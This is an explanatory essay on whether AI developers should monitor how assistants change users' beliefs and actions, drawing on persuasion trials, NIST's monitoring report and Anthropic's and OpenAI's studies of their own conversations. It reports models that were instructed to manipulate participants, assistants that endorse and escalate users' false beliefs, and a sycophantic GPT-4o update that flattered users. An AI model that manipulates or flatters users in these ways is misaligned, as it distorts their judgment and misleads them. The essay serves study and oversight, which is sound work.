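# Should AI developers monitor how their assistants change users' beliefs and behaviour?

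## What is outcome monitoring, and how does it differ from testing what an assistant says?

The companies that develop AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini check what the assistants say, using test questions before release and sometimes studying logs of their conversations with users afterwards. These checks are called output testing. They cover the assistant's words but don't measure their effect on people. Outcome monitoring measures, after release, what users believe, feel or do as a result of using an assistant.

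Outcome monitoring appears to be uncommon. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) write in *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that platforms rarely observe whether a conversation later changed a user's behaviour, improved the user's knowledge or helped with the original problem. Their paper argues a position and is not a survey of companies.

### Four things a developer could watch

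In an invented case, a claims handler at an insurance company is unhappy with her manager. Over six weeks she has eleven chats with an assistant about whether to leave. The assistant sympathises, helps her list the arguments on each side, asks once about her savings, and tells her in several chats that her reasons sound well thought through. In the seventh week she resigns.

The developer could monitor the assistant's outputs by checking whether each reply, taken alone, is accurate and within policy. It could look at all eleven chats together to see whether the replies became more favourable to leaving, whether the assistant stopped raising alternatives, and whether she came back more and more often. It could ask her some weeks later what she thinks and what part she believes the assistant played. Or it could find out what she did outside the chats, since she resigned in an email to her employer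 that the developer never sees.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, separate system behaviour, interaction patterns and user outcomes in much the same way, and warn against treating one as a substitute for another. Outcomes are worth dividing further into what users report and what they do, because people's accounts of their own decisions are unreliable. The claims handler may sincerely credit the assistant with a choice she had already made, or may say in a survey that she is content while she is trying to get her old job back.

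### Why the replies do not reveal the effect

A reply can look harmless and still mislead. Suppose the assistant tells the claims handler that many people feel better after leaving a job they dislike. She is in debt but hasn't mentioned it, and she takes a remark about people in general as a forecast about herself. A reviewer would pass the reply and couldn't detect the misunderstanding, because it depends on facts the handler never typed.

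Alarming replies can also fail to change what anyone believes or does. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, provides the best evidence. It reports nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants stated a view on a policy, an investment or a food supplement, then either discussed it with the model Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards with no AI involved. The researchers gave the model a hidden goal of persuading participants. In one version they told it to use specific manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in another they didn't ask for those tactics and told it not to deceive. Afterwards they measured whether participants' views had changed and whether participants would act on them, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part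 of their payment.

In the policy experiments, the only ones where the team counted manipulative tactics, these tactics appeared in 30.3% of replies from the model with explicit instructions and 8.8% of replies from the other. A developer that looked only at outputs would have rated the first version more than three times as bad as the second. But the two groups of participants did not differ significantly on any of the four measures of belief and behaviour. Explicit instructions did produce more change on one of the two belief measures in the finance experiments and on one in the health experiments.

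Akbulut and colleagues also found that appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in the direction the model was pushing, while disparaging other people was associated with more. These correlations are exploratory, and the model may have used appeals to fear when a participant was already resisting. The researchers regard manipulation as wrong whether or not it works, and on that view counting manipulative replies is useful in its own right.

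Some influence is too gradual for a developer to find in any single chat. The eleven conversations about the insurance job could together push the user towards resigning without any of them containing that advice. Anderson and colleagues argue that tests confined to a single session miss this kind of influence, in which repeated nudges add up to a changed belief or habit. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a study of real conversations between chatbots and people who developed false beliefs, gives an extreme example. Some exchanges appeared to begin as role-play or fiction and gradually turned into sincere delusion. The study recommends safeguards that detect escalation across many turns.

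Reading the chats together is therefore better than reading replies one at a time, but it still doesn't measure the user. Li, Jiang and Liu point out that a conversation history omits how the user interpreted the replies, what other advice she received and what happened outside the chat. For example, the claims handler may have a sister who had spent a year telling her to leave.

An assistant's messages can do well in tests without helping its users. *When LLMs Can't Help* (Li, Balloccu and colleagues, 2025) studied two additions to a diet-coaching chatbot: a language model that reworded its stock messages, and another that offered counselling about eating. In a preliminary test of the rewording, people preferred the new messages about 65% of the time and judged 72% of them more natural. The researchers then ran a seven-week trial in 2024 with 81 people, who kept food diaries and filled in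 a weekly questionnaire about their mood. The new features brought no consistent benefit in diet, mood or use of the chatbot. Of eighteen comparisons between groups on calories and nutrients, one reached statistical significance, about what chance alone would produce. With fewer than thirty people in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit, and the model was small and is now old. But the study measured the chatbot's effect on users separately from the quality of its wording, and found that the wording people preferred did not consistently improve what users ate.

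### What would have happened anyway

Even if the developer learns that the claims handler resigned, it does not know whether the assistant influenced her decision. The assistant's causal effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe that difference for one person, because she cannot both use the assistant and not use it during the same six weeks.

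Comparing heavy users of an assistant with light users is misleading because the two groups already differ, a problem called confounding. Suppose that people who discuss their jobs with an assistant every day resign more often than people who do so once. The daily users were probably unhappier at work to begin with, and unhappiness leads to both more chats and more resignations. Li, Jiang and Liu illustrate confounding with a four-week chatbot trial by Fang and colleagues. The type of chatbot and conversation that participants received had no significant effect on the outcomes measured, but participants who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse. Because the researchers did not control how much each person used it, heavy use may have caused the worse outcomes, or people who were already struggling may have used it more.

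A randomised trial removes this difficulty by assigning people to conditions by chance, so that the groups are alike on average at the start. The economist Steven Levitt ran one on the decision in the example for *Heads or Tails* (2016), later published in *The Review of Economic Studies* (Levitt, 2021). He set up a website where people who could not make up their minds could toss a virtual coin to decide. They tossed it 2,186 times for the question "Should I quit my job?" Two months later, people whose toss came up "quit" were 5.9 percentage points more likely to have quit than people whose toss came up "stay", with a margin of error of about four points either way. At six months the gap was 7.0 points.

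Levitt's data also show how much a naive comparison can mislead. Two months after the toss, people who had quit rated their happiness 1.6 points higher, on a ten-point scale, than people who had stayed. But across the whole study, people who made a change were younger, less often married and on lower incomes than those who did not. To separate the effect of quitting from such differences, Levitt divided the difference in happiness between people told to quit and people told to stay by the difference in the share of each group that quit. This reduced the estimate to 0.9 points, too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. At six months the same method gave a gain of 5.2 points, with a margin of error almost as large. The estimates were imprecise because the coin had swayed few people.

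Across all the decisions in the study, the coin's effect shrank from 24.9 points at two months to 21.1 at six, and Levitt infers that some of the changes would have happened anyway, only later. A developer that surveyed an assistant's users only once, soon after their chats, would count people who were going to change anyway as fully persuaded. People who had obeyed the coin were also more likely to answer the survey. Some participants had named a friend or relative who could confirm what they did. According to these friends and relatives, on the important decisions, 86.0% of people who had obeyed the coin returned the two-month survey, against 79.9% of those who had not. This difference in response rates makes the survey overstate the coin's influence, which is a reason to look for evidence of behaviour beyond users' own reports.

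We can't judge from Levitt's study how persuasive an assistant is, because a coin gives no reasons and the volunteers had chosen to consult one. The study does show that a researcher with random assignment and well over a thousand replies can detect an effect of a few percentage points on a major life decision.

A developer could randomise by using a holdout group, a set of users chosen by chance not to receive a feature. Suppose it introduces a memory function that lets the assistant recall earlier chats, but switches it off for a random 5% of users. It later asks both groups whether they have resigned from a job. If 8% of users with memory have resigned and 7% of those without, the function caused about one extra resignation per hundred users, provided that the groups are large enough to rule out chance. The developer still could not tell whether the function caused the claims handler's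 resignation. It also could not tell from the average whether the function had helped some users leave bad jobs and pushed others out of good ones, unless it had planned in advance to analyse those groups separately.

### Where effects on people fall in NIST's scheme

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) surveys post-release monitoring, drawing on three workshops with practitioners and a review of 87 papers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published it in March 2026 as AI 800-4. The report sorts monitoring into six categories and lists the gaps and obstacles that practitioners and researchers described for each.

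| Category | Question it addresses | Gaps and obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Comparing models; setting baselines; detecting decline; lack of reliable reference data; effort of long-term tracking |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Hidden costs; logs scattered across systems |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people and of high quality? | Little research on feedback between people and AI; poor understanding of users' intentions, perceptions and behaviour; little knowledge of who the users are; neglected usage data; burden of collecting feedback |
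| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Detecting deceptive behaviour by the system |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws and rules? | Little tracking of breaches of terms of service; complicated policy landscape |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | No settled measures of benefit to people; incident logs that miss widespread effects; difficulty of tracing openly released models |

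Two of NIST's monitoring categories, human factors and large-scale impacts, cover effects on people, but neither fits them well. NIST defines human factors monitoring as the measurement of interactions between people and the system, and gives transparency and high-quality outputs as examples of its purpose. Large-scale impacts monitoring covers properties of the system with wide downstream consequences. The claims handler's resignation happens after the interaction ends and is too small to count as a wide consequence. Rao and colleagues also limit the report to the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, leaving out social and economic indicators. They come closest to her case with a workshop participant's question about how to document "how users change behavior based on using these systems", which they list as a gap without offering a method.

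Human factors has the longest list of gaps and obstacles of the six. It also took up a larger share of the workshop discussion than of the published literature, and Rao and colleagues suggest that these two facts together could mean the area is "relatively underexplored". Participants doubted that pop-up surveys, the simplest remedy, would work, because users tend to ignore them or answer only when unhappy. Under large-scale impacts, the report raises the problem of harm spread so thinly over thousands of people that nobody can observe it in any one of them. Comparing randomly chosen groups is most useful in this situation, but none of the six definitions calls for it. Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, in *Position: Governments Need to Increase and Interconnect Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, do ask for evidence that causally links AI use to its impacts, and want governments to help collect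 it.

NIST's report records what practitioners and researchers think is missing. It is not an audit, and developers may measure more than they publish.

### The question in three parts

Whether developers should monitor outcomes depends first on whether anyone can measure them. A developer would have to estimate, with useful precision, how many people resigned from jobs they would have kept without the assistant, or how many accepted a false belief they would otherwise have rejected.

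The measurement must also be worth making. Participants in the NIST workshops said that thorough monitoring is expensive and difficult to do without invading users' privacy. The developer can learn that the claims handler resigned only by asking her or by obtaining information about her life that she never gave to the assistant. It must also experiment on its users to learn whether the assistant was responsible.

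A final question is whether the law should require developers to monitor outcomes. One NIST participant complained of a "lack of requirements (or more generally incentives)" for companies to worry about harm to people, and a legal duty would create such a requirement. Other participants said that there are no agreed standards for monitoring, so legislators who imposed the duty now would also have to decide what counts as fulfilling it.

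## How far do assistants change what people believe and do?

A ten-minute conversation with a language model instructed to persuade can move people's political opinions by about ten points on a 100-point scale, though most of the shift fades within a year. Models can also get people to sign petitions and donate money, and most people who discuss a personal problem with one later report following its advice. Studies lasting a few weeks have found small effects or none on well-being and relationships. Nearly all of this evidence comes from trials with paid volunteers and specially configured models, so it is better evidence of what assistants can do than of what they do in ordinary use. A study of ChatGPT by OpenAI and MIT is a partial exception.

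### Political opinions

The largest trials, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), recruited 76,977 adults in Britain, who rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. Those in the treatment group then discussed the issue for an average of nine minutes with one of 19 models instructed to argue for a fixed position, and rated the statement again. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o moved the average rating by 11.8 points, and the August 2024 version moved it by 8.6. These figures are average shifts along the scale, not percentages of people who changed sides.

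In a direct comparison, the newer version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the older one. The researchers thought the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the further training a developer gives a model after it has learned from general text. This matters for monitoring because a developer could make its assistant noticeably more persuasive in a routine update without knowing it.

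Models were most persuasive when they filled the conversation with factual claims. An instruction to use facts and evidence produced an average shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive. It also reduced the share of claims by the March version of GPT-4o that passed a fact-check, from 78% under other instructions to 62%. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Lin and colleagues (2025) also found that models in their experiments persuaded voters in the United States, Canada and Poland by presenting relevant facts and evidence.

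A month after the British trials, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. A newer study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared models with human persuaders, including world champion debaters, on ten British policy questions. The models' effect was 4.6 points larger than even the debaters'. In September 2026 the researchers surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, in most cases about ten months after their conversation. Among them, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

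One conversation still had a small effect after most of a year. The team registered its plans for the main experiments in advance, but not its plan for the follow-up. Still, people who had talked to a model and people who had talked to a human were equally likely to answer the later survey, which makes it less likely that the difference between the two groups arose from who replied.

Participants in the debater study were also poor judges of whether the persuader had misled them. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match) with participants' sense that the persuader "lied or made things up". A developer would therefore learn very little by asking users whether its assistant had told them anything untrue.

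### False beliefs

The same techniques can correct a false belief. In a 2024 experiment by Costello and colleagues, people told a model which conspiracy theory they believed and why, and the model answered their reasons with evidence. Their belief fell by about a fifth, and the reduction lasted at least two months. Costello and other colleagues have since found that models can also persuade people to believe conspiracy theories.

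Correcting someone's belief does not necessarily teach them to recognise the next falsehood. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, tested this with 67 people over four weeks. At each of three sessions, participants judged whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot instructed to argue for the correct answer, and afterwards judged new items alone. With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points. But their unaided accuracy on new items was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session. Almost all of the decline came from participants judging fake items to be real.

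The paper interprets the decline as a sign of dependence on the chatbot, but the trial can't establish that. Every participant followed the same procedure, so no group judged news for four weeks without a chatbot. Boredom or tiredness at the end of a 40-minute session could produce the same pattern. Accuracy at the start of each session, before anyone had used the chatbot, fell by only 6.8 points, a change that chance could explain. It is safer to conclude that people learned no detectable skill from a month of persuasive correction.

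### From belief to action

A developer that measured only beliefs would miss some of an assistant's influence on behaviour. The best evidence is *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), which reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. After talking to a model for about seven minutes, participants could sign a real petition on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, and submitted the form. Participants who had talked to a persuasive model were more likely to sign than those who had chatted to a model about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

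The versions of the model that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was 0.05 across fifteen combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, which compared eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18. Filling the conversation with information about the issue was the most effective strategy for changing attitudes and the least effective for getting signatures. With only fifteen and eight points to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship, but they clearly did not find the close one a developer would need to use changes in belief as a measure of changes in behaviour.

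Attitudes changed mostly among participants who did not already support the cause, while signing rose mostly among those who did. The claims handler who resigned from her insurance job may resemble the second group. If she already wanted to leave, the assistant could have led her to resign that month without changing her opinion of the job.

In the manipulation experiments by Akbulut and colleagues, a model could change participants' beliefs and actions. The results differed by subject and country, so a developer can't assume that a result for one subject or country holds for another. The stakes were deliberately low because causing participants real harm would be unethical.

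Effects on action seem to fade too. In the last experiment of the debater study, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share they gave by 21.3 percentage points, compared with 6.6 points for professional fundraisers. When the team offered a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later, it could no longer detect an effect of either. But signing a petition, donating or resigning can have consequences that last after the influence behind the action has faded.

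### Personal advice over several weeks

Political persuasion is a small part of what people use assistants for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran a trial closer to the claims handler's situation. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the model's advice. The rate was above 60% even for high-stakes advice.

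That figure does not measure influence. In the control group, which was given advice about hobbies, 59.5% also said they had followed it. The 16-point gap therefore compares two kinds of advice, and neither percentage measures how many people did something they would not otherwise have done. The answers are also self-reported, and people may have wanted to seem cooperative.

The trial's evidence on well-being is clearer, because the researchers asked both groups the same questions. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than people who had discussed hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had disappeared, and the margin of error was narrow enough to rule out all but a small effect in either direction. People who followed the advice felt better than people who ignored it, but the same was true of hobby advice. Perhaps people who are ready to change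 something are more likely both to follow advice and to feel better.

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic version of GPT-4o, a neutral version, a version that challenged the user's views, or no AI. Participants with an AI had twelve conversations about personal matters over three weeks. Those with the sycophantic version rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral version. The difference is about 0.2 standard deviations, which means that if the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the neutral group was more satisfied than about 58% of the sycophantic group.

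People in the sycophantic group also came closer to treating the AI's advice as equal to that of friends and family, by a similar margin. But they did not spend less time with other people or feel less understood by them, at least within three weeks. The change in how satisfied they felt with their social lives needs to be replicated, because satisfaction was an exploratory measure rather than one of the trial's four primary outcomes.

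*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, September 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial of personalisation. Each day, 992 people sought relationship advice from one of three models: one that remembered earlier conversations, one that had their answers to a detailed questionnaire, or one that knew nothing about them. How close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, depended more on repeated exposure than on personalisation. Personalisation did affect how people sought advice and shared information. Since all three groups used an AI, the trial can't separate the effect of five days with an assistant from the effect of answering the same questions five days running. The researchers also designed it to detect differences of 0.3 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed effects as small as those in the sycophancy trial.

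### Influence that users did not ask for

A writing assistant can influence users' opinions while they are thinking about wording, whereas people who debate a policy with a chatbot know that the policy is under discussion. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant configured to favour one side. The assistant affected the opinions in the posts and those the writers gave in a survey afterwards. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (first released in 2024, now cited in a 2026 version) then found that biased autocomplete suggestions shift attitudes on other societal issues.

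*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers the explanation that people who write with suggestions on the screen spend less effort recalling ideas and more judging and extending the ones they are shown. If so, the suggestions influence writers' opinions by determining which considerations come to mind, and the writers may never feel persuaded.

In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) gave 304 people single AI answers to factual questions and matters of opinion. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. A surprising number of participants moved away from the AI's position, often because they had misread it.

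A small average effect can hide large differences between people. Jocelyn Shen and colleagues at MIT and Carnegie Mellon had more than 1,000 people ask GPT-4o for personal advice, in some cases after secretly instructing it to serve interests other than the user's. According to *Measuring Models' Manipulation*, an article about the work from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the median change of belief under those instructions was 3.3 points out of 100, with a standard deviation of about 22. Many people's beliefs hardly changed, but some changed a lot, and those are the people a developer worried about harm needs to find.

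### From trials to ordinary use

These trials differ from ordinary use in ways that could make the estimates either too high or too low.

Paying participants probably makes the measured effects too large, because it keeps people in conversations that most would never start or would soon leave. In the 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues let participants stop after two exchanges and found that they averaged seven. This suggests real interest, but the team still doubts that people would sustain such discussions outside a survey. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, a paper led by Google researchers, add that volunteers who talk on a schedule and know they are being recorded may not behave like people using an assistant for their own purposes. They may say what they think the researchers want to hear, which would inflate the results, or hold back private matters,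 which would shrink them. The ten-month follow-up is evidence against participants simply trying to please the researchers, since few people would keep that up for so long.

The estimates from the political trials are also higher because the assistants were instructed to persuade. An assistant asked about tax policy normally has no such instructions, so these estimates are closer to an upper limit for ordinary political conversation than to a typical effect. They are a fair guide to what would happen if a developer, or a business that builds on its model, did instruct an assistant to persuade.

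The effect of assigning topics is harder to predict. People change their minds more easily on questions they have never thought about, so studies that assign a policy question may overstate how much an assistant can change settled convictions. But someone who raises a subject unprompted is often in the middle of a decision, like the volunteers who tossed Levitt's coin, and a small push may be enough to settle it. In the sycophancy trial, Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics in which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship, because uncritical support does the most damage in those cases. Their estimate is therefore probably too high for the average conversation.

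Studies with short follow-up can overstate or understate an assistant's lasting effect. The effect of one conversation fades, so a same-day measurement overstates what lasts. Repeated conversations could renew or add to the effect, which a trial of a single conversation would miss. The little evidence on whether effects accumulate is mixed. Over the three weeks of the sycophancy trial, people felt increasingly understood by the AI, while their mood after each conversation and their certainty in their own views stayed level or fell. That trial also wiped the model's memory between conversations, and assistants that remember their users might have stronger effects.

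Safeguards in the trials may make harm look rarer than it is. In the personal advice trial, Luettgau and colleagues ran a filter that caught and replaced harmful replies before participants saw them, and they recruited from the general population rather than from people in crisis. They found no lasting damage, but that is weak evidence that a distressed person who talks to an assistant for months would be unharmed.

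Most of the political trials compare a persuasive conversation with no persuasion, but in ordinary life a person without an assistant would have read a newspaper or asked a friend, and might have changed their mind anyway. The assistant's net effect is therefore smaller than the effect measured in the trials.

### The size of effect to look for

A developer can compare one version of its product with another, but it can rarely compare its users with similar people who have no assistant. The differences between versions are smaller than the headline effects. The trials contain several comparisons between versions, shown below with the ten-month political result for scale.

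| Comparison | Outcome | Difference | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer or older version of GPT-4o | Political opinion, same day | 3.5 points out of 100 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Model with or without information about the user | Political opinion, same day | 0.4 points out of 100 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 |
| Model with or without information about the user | Reported following advice, after two to three weeks | 4.1 percentage points | Luettgau and colleagues |
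| Sycophantic or neutral model | Satisfaction with social interactions, over three weeks | 0.19 points on a seven-point scale | Ibrahim and colleagues |
| Persuasive or neutral conversation | Political opinion, after about ten months | 1.9 points out of 100 | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 |

Lasting differences between versions would be smaller still. If the 3.5-point gap between the two versions of GPT-4o faded at the same rate as the effect in the ten-month study, about half a point would remain, though this is a rough projection from two separate studies. A monitoring programme would need to detect differences of half a point to four points out of 100 in beliefs, a few percentage points in actions, and 0.2 standard deviations or less in feelings about other people.

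Serious harm could be harder to detect than any of these. In the personal advice trial, about 6% to 8% of participants in every group, including the one that talked about hobbies, got measurably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety within two to three weeks. A feature that harmed one extra user in 200 would raise the rate from, say, 7% to 7.5%. None of these trials was large enough to detect that increase, which would mean half a million people for a product with 100 million users.

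## What do developers measure now, and what do conversation records leave out?

A developer can study far more people than any of these trials did, because it has records of what its users type. Anthropic and OpenAI have both used conversation records to estimate how often their assistants confirm false beliefs or users come to depend on them emotionally. The estimates cover millions of chats but rarely show what happened after a chat ended. OpenAI came closer to monitoring outcomes when it surveyed its users and ran a four-week randomised trial with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Google DeepMind's trials of manipulation and personalisation also measured effects on people, but they used recruited participants rather than people using Gemini for their own purposes.

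### How Clio summarises conversations

Anthropic studies conversation records with Clio, a system that uses language models to describe and group conversations so that staff can see patterns without reading the conversations themselves (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024).

Clio first extracts a few attributes from each conversation in a sample. Software counts the turns, and a model that has been told to leave out private details writes a short description of the topic or task. One of the claims handler's chats might be described as "user asks whether they can afford to leave a job".

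Clio then turns each description into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The k-means algorithm sorts the descriptions into groups. It assigns each description to the nearest of a fixed number of centres, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. Clio discards groups that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.

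For each remaining group, a model uses some examples to write a title and summary, again without private details. A further check deletes any group whose summary could still identify a person, a small business or a village. Clio then arranges the groups, which can number in the thousands, under a few dozen broad headings for staff to browse.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing, though real conversations are probably messier. They also audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final summaries. They could not mathematically guarantee privacy, because such guarantees are difficult to apply to written summaries. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from these summaries.

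Clio is cheap. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81, so expense is no reason for a developer to leave its records unexamined.

The privacy protections also limit what Anthropic can learn. According to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, the company looks only at broad patterns when it uses Clio for research, and never at one person's behaviour. An analyst could learn that thousands of people ask about leaving their jobs, but not that one of them asked eleven times in six weeks and grew more certain each time. Anthropic runs a separate version for safety work, and a small number of authorised staff can trace its results to individual accounts.

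### Conversations that could distort a user's judgment

In January 2026 Anthropic published the largest study of this kind, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026). It analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025 for disempowerment potential, meaning a risk that the conversation would distort the user's beliefs, value judgments or actions.

Reality distortion potential is the risk that a user comes away with false beliefs, for instance because the assistant agrees with their unfounded suspicion that the neighbours are spying on them. Value judgment distortion potential arises when a user lets the assistant decide moral questions, such as whether a partner is a bad person. Action distortion potential arises when the assistant takes over decisions or actions that ought to reflect the user's own values, for instance by writing the message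 that ends a relationship.

A small model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on each kind of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That standard is lenient, since a random guess would meet it at least half the time. The small model also wrongly removed just over a tenth of the relevant conversations. The rates are therefore approximate, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge.

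Severe cases were rare. The most common of the three kinds, severe reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 cases of this kind daily. This figure illustrates scale and is not an estimate for ChatGPT or Gemini, because other assistants have different users and respond differently.

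The average also combines topics with very different rates. Moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A developer could therefore halve the overall rate by attracting more programmers, even if its conversations about relationships stayed the same.

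Personal topics are also common on ChatGPT. About 15% of conversations seek life advice, and nearly half of those are about relationships and other problems between people, according to an internal OpenAI document that an employee gave to *The New York Times*. *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the company's researchers also warned that ChatGPT's relationship advice can inflame emotions.

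In the Claude conversations, reality distortion came mostly from the assistant agreeing with users and seldom from it inventing claims. Users brought a suspicion or a grand idea about themselves, the assistant emphatically endorsed it, and they returned with a bigger one. Most of these conversations escalated, while those in which users asked for moral verdicts usually stayed at the same level. About one conversation in 300 contained signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis, and disempowerment potential was more common among vulnerable users.

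### Why the study measures potential

Sharma and colleagues compare disempowerment potential to a patient's position with a doctor. The patient is at risk because the doctor controls the prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. Whether the patient is worse off depends on how the doctor uses that power and what the patient wants. A transcript rarely contains the equivalent information about a user. It may show that someone asked for a resignation letter, but usually not whether they sent it or whether resigning fitted their values.

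Privacy restrictions also limited the researchers to one transcript at a time. The claims handler would probably not have appeared among the serious cases, because in each chat she asked for an opinion but made the decision herself, which the rating scheme treats as mild at most. Any pressure on her came from the repetition, and the study could not have connected her eleven chats.

A few transcripts did show what happened next, usually because the user returned to the conversation to describe it. In 0.048% of conversations, or roughly 700 of the 1.5 million, the researchers found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. Most of these users still held the belief, and some had cancelled subscriptions, ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. In another 0.018%, or about 270 conversations, users had done something that seemed to conflict with their own values. Typically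 they regretted sending a partner or relative a message the assistant had written, in one case because "it wasn't me".

Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as a probable lower bound, because most people who regret following advice never return to say so. That is reasonable for the number of users who end up with distorted beliefs or regretted actions, but the assistant may have caused fewer cases than that. Someone who believes the police are following them may have believed it before opening the chat, and might have confronted a neighbour anyway.

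The team recommends interviews, analysis of several conversations by the same user, and randomised trials as the next steps.

### When users approve of the problem

Developers also learn from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a reply. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 Claude interactions that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher thumbs-up rate than average.

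The ratings were also above average when the user appeared to have adopted a false belief. They were well below average when the user had acted against their own values or accepted a moral judgment that wasn't really theirs, probably because the signs of those outcomes often include regret. So approval ratings can reveal some harm that users recognise, but someone who has just accepted a falsehood has no reason to complain about it.

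This is a problem for training as well as for monitoring, because developers use human preferences to teach models which replies are good. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a system that scores replies during training by predicting which ones people would prefer, on replies to 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt an assistant into taking over the user's judgment. Selecting the highest-scoring replies did not make disempowering answers much more common, even though users had seemed to prefer such answers, but it did not make them much less common either.

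Users can approve of a model that is sycophantic, as OpenAI found in April 2025 when it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. By the company's account, the update did well on its standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was flattering them and praising bad ideas, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

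The trial with users was an A/B test, which randomly assigns people to different versions of a product. OpenAI could therefore estimate the causal effect of a new version on real users, and it used this method to find out whether they liked the update. If it had asked them a week later how sure they were of a decision they had discussed with ChatGPT, it might have noticed the problem, although a small test would have missed a small effect.

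### A rise without a known cause

The share of rated Claude interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 in May.

The new models may have contributed to the rise, but it continued over several months, and a rise caused only by their release should have been more sudden. A shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it, because the rate also rose within those topics. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude. Or, as the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary work, so emotional conversations became a larger share of the rated conversations. Sharma and colleagues don't determine the cause.

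The researchers had to use rated interactions because Anthropic deletes most other conversations after a limited period. The raters had chosen to give feedback, and nobody knows how that group changed during the year. Anthropic could have isolated the effect of the release by keeping a holdout group on the older model for some weeks.

### What OpenAI and MIT added

OpenAI's research with the MIT Media Lab went beyond conversation records by asking users about themselves. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that the company had never before studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The research began after OpenAI introduced a voice mode so humanlike that some early testers told the assistant they would miss it.

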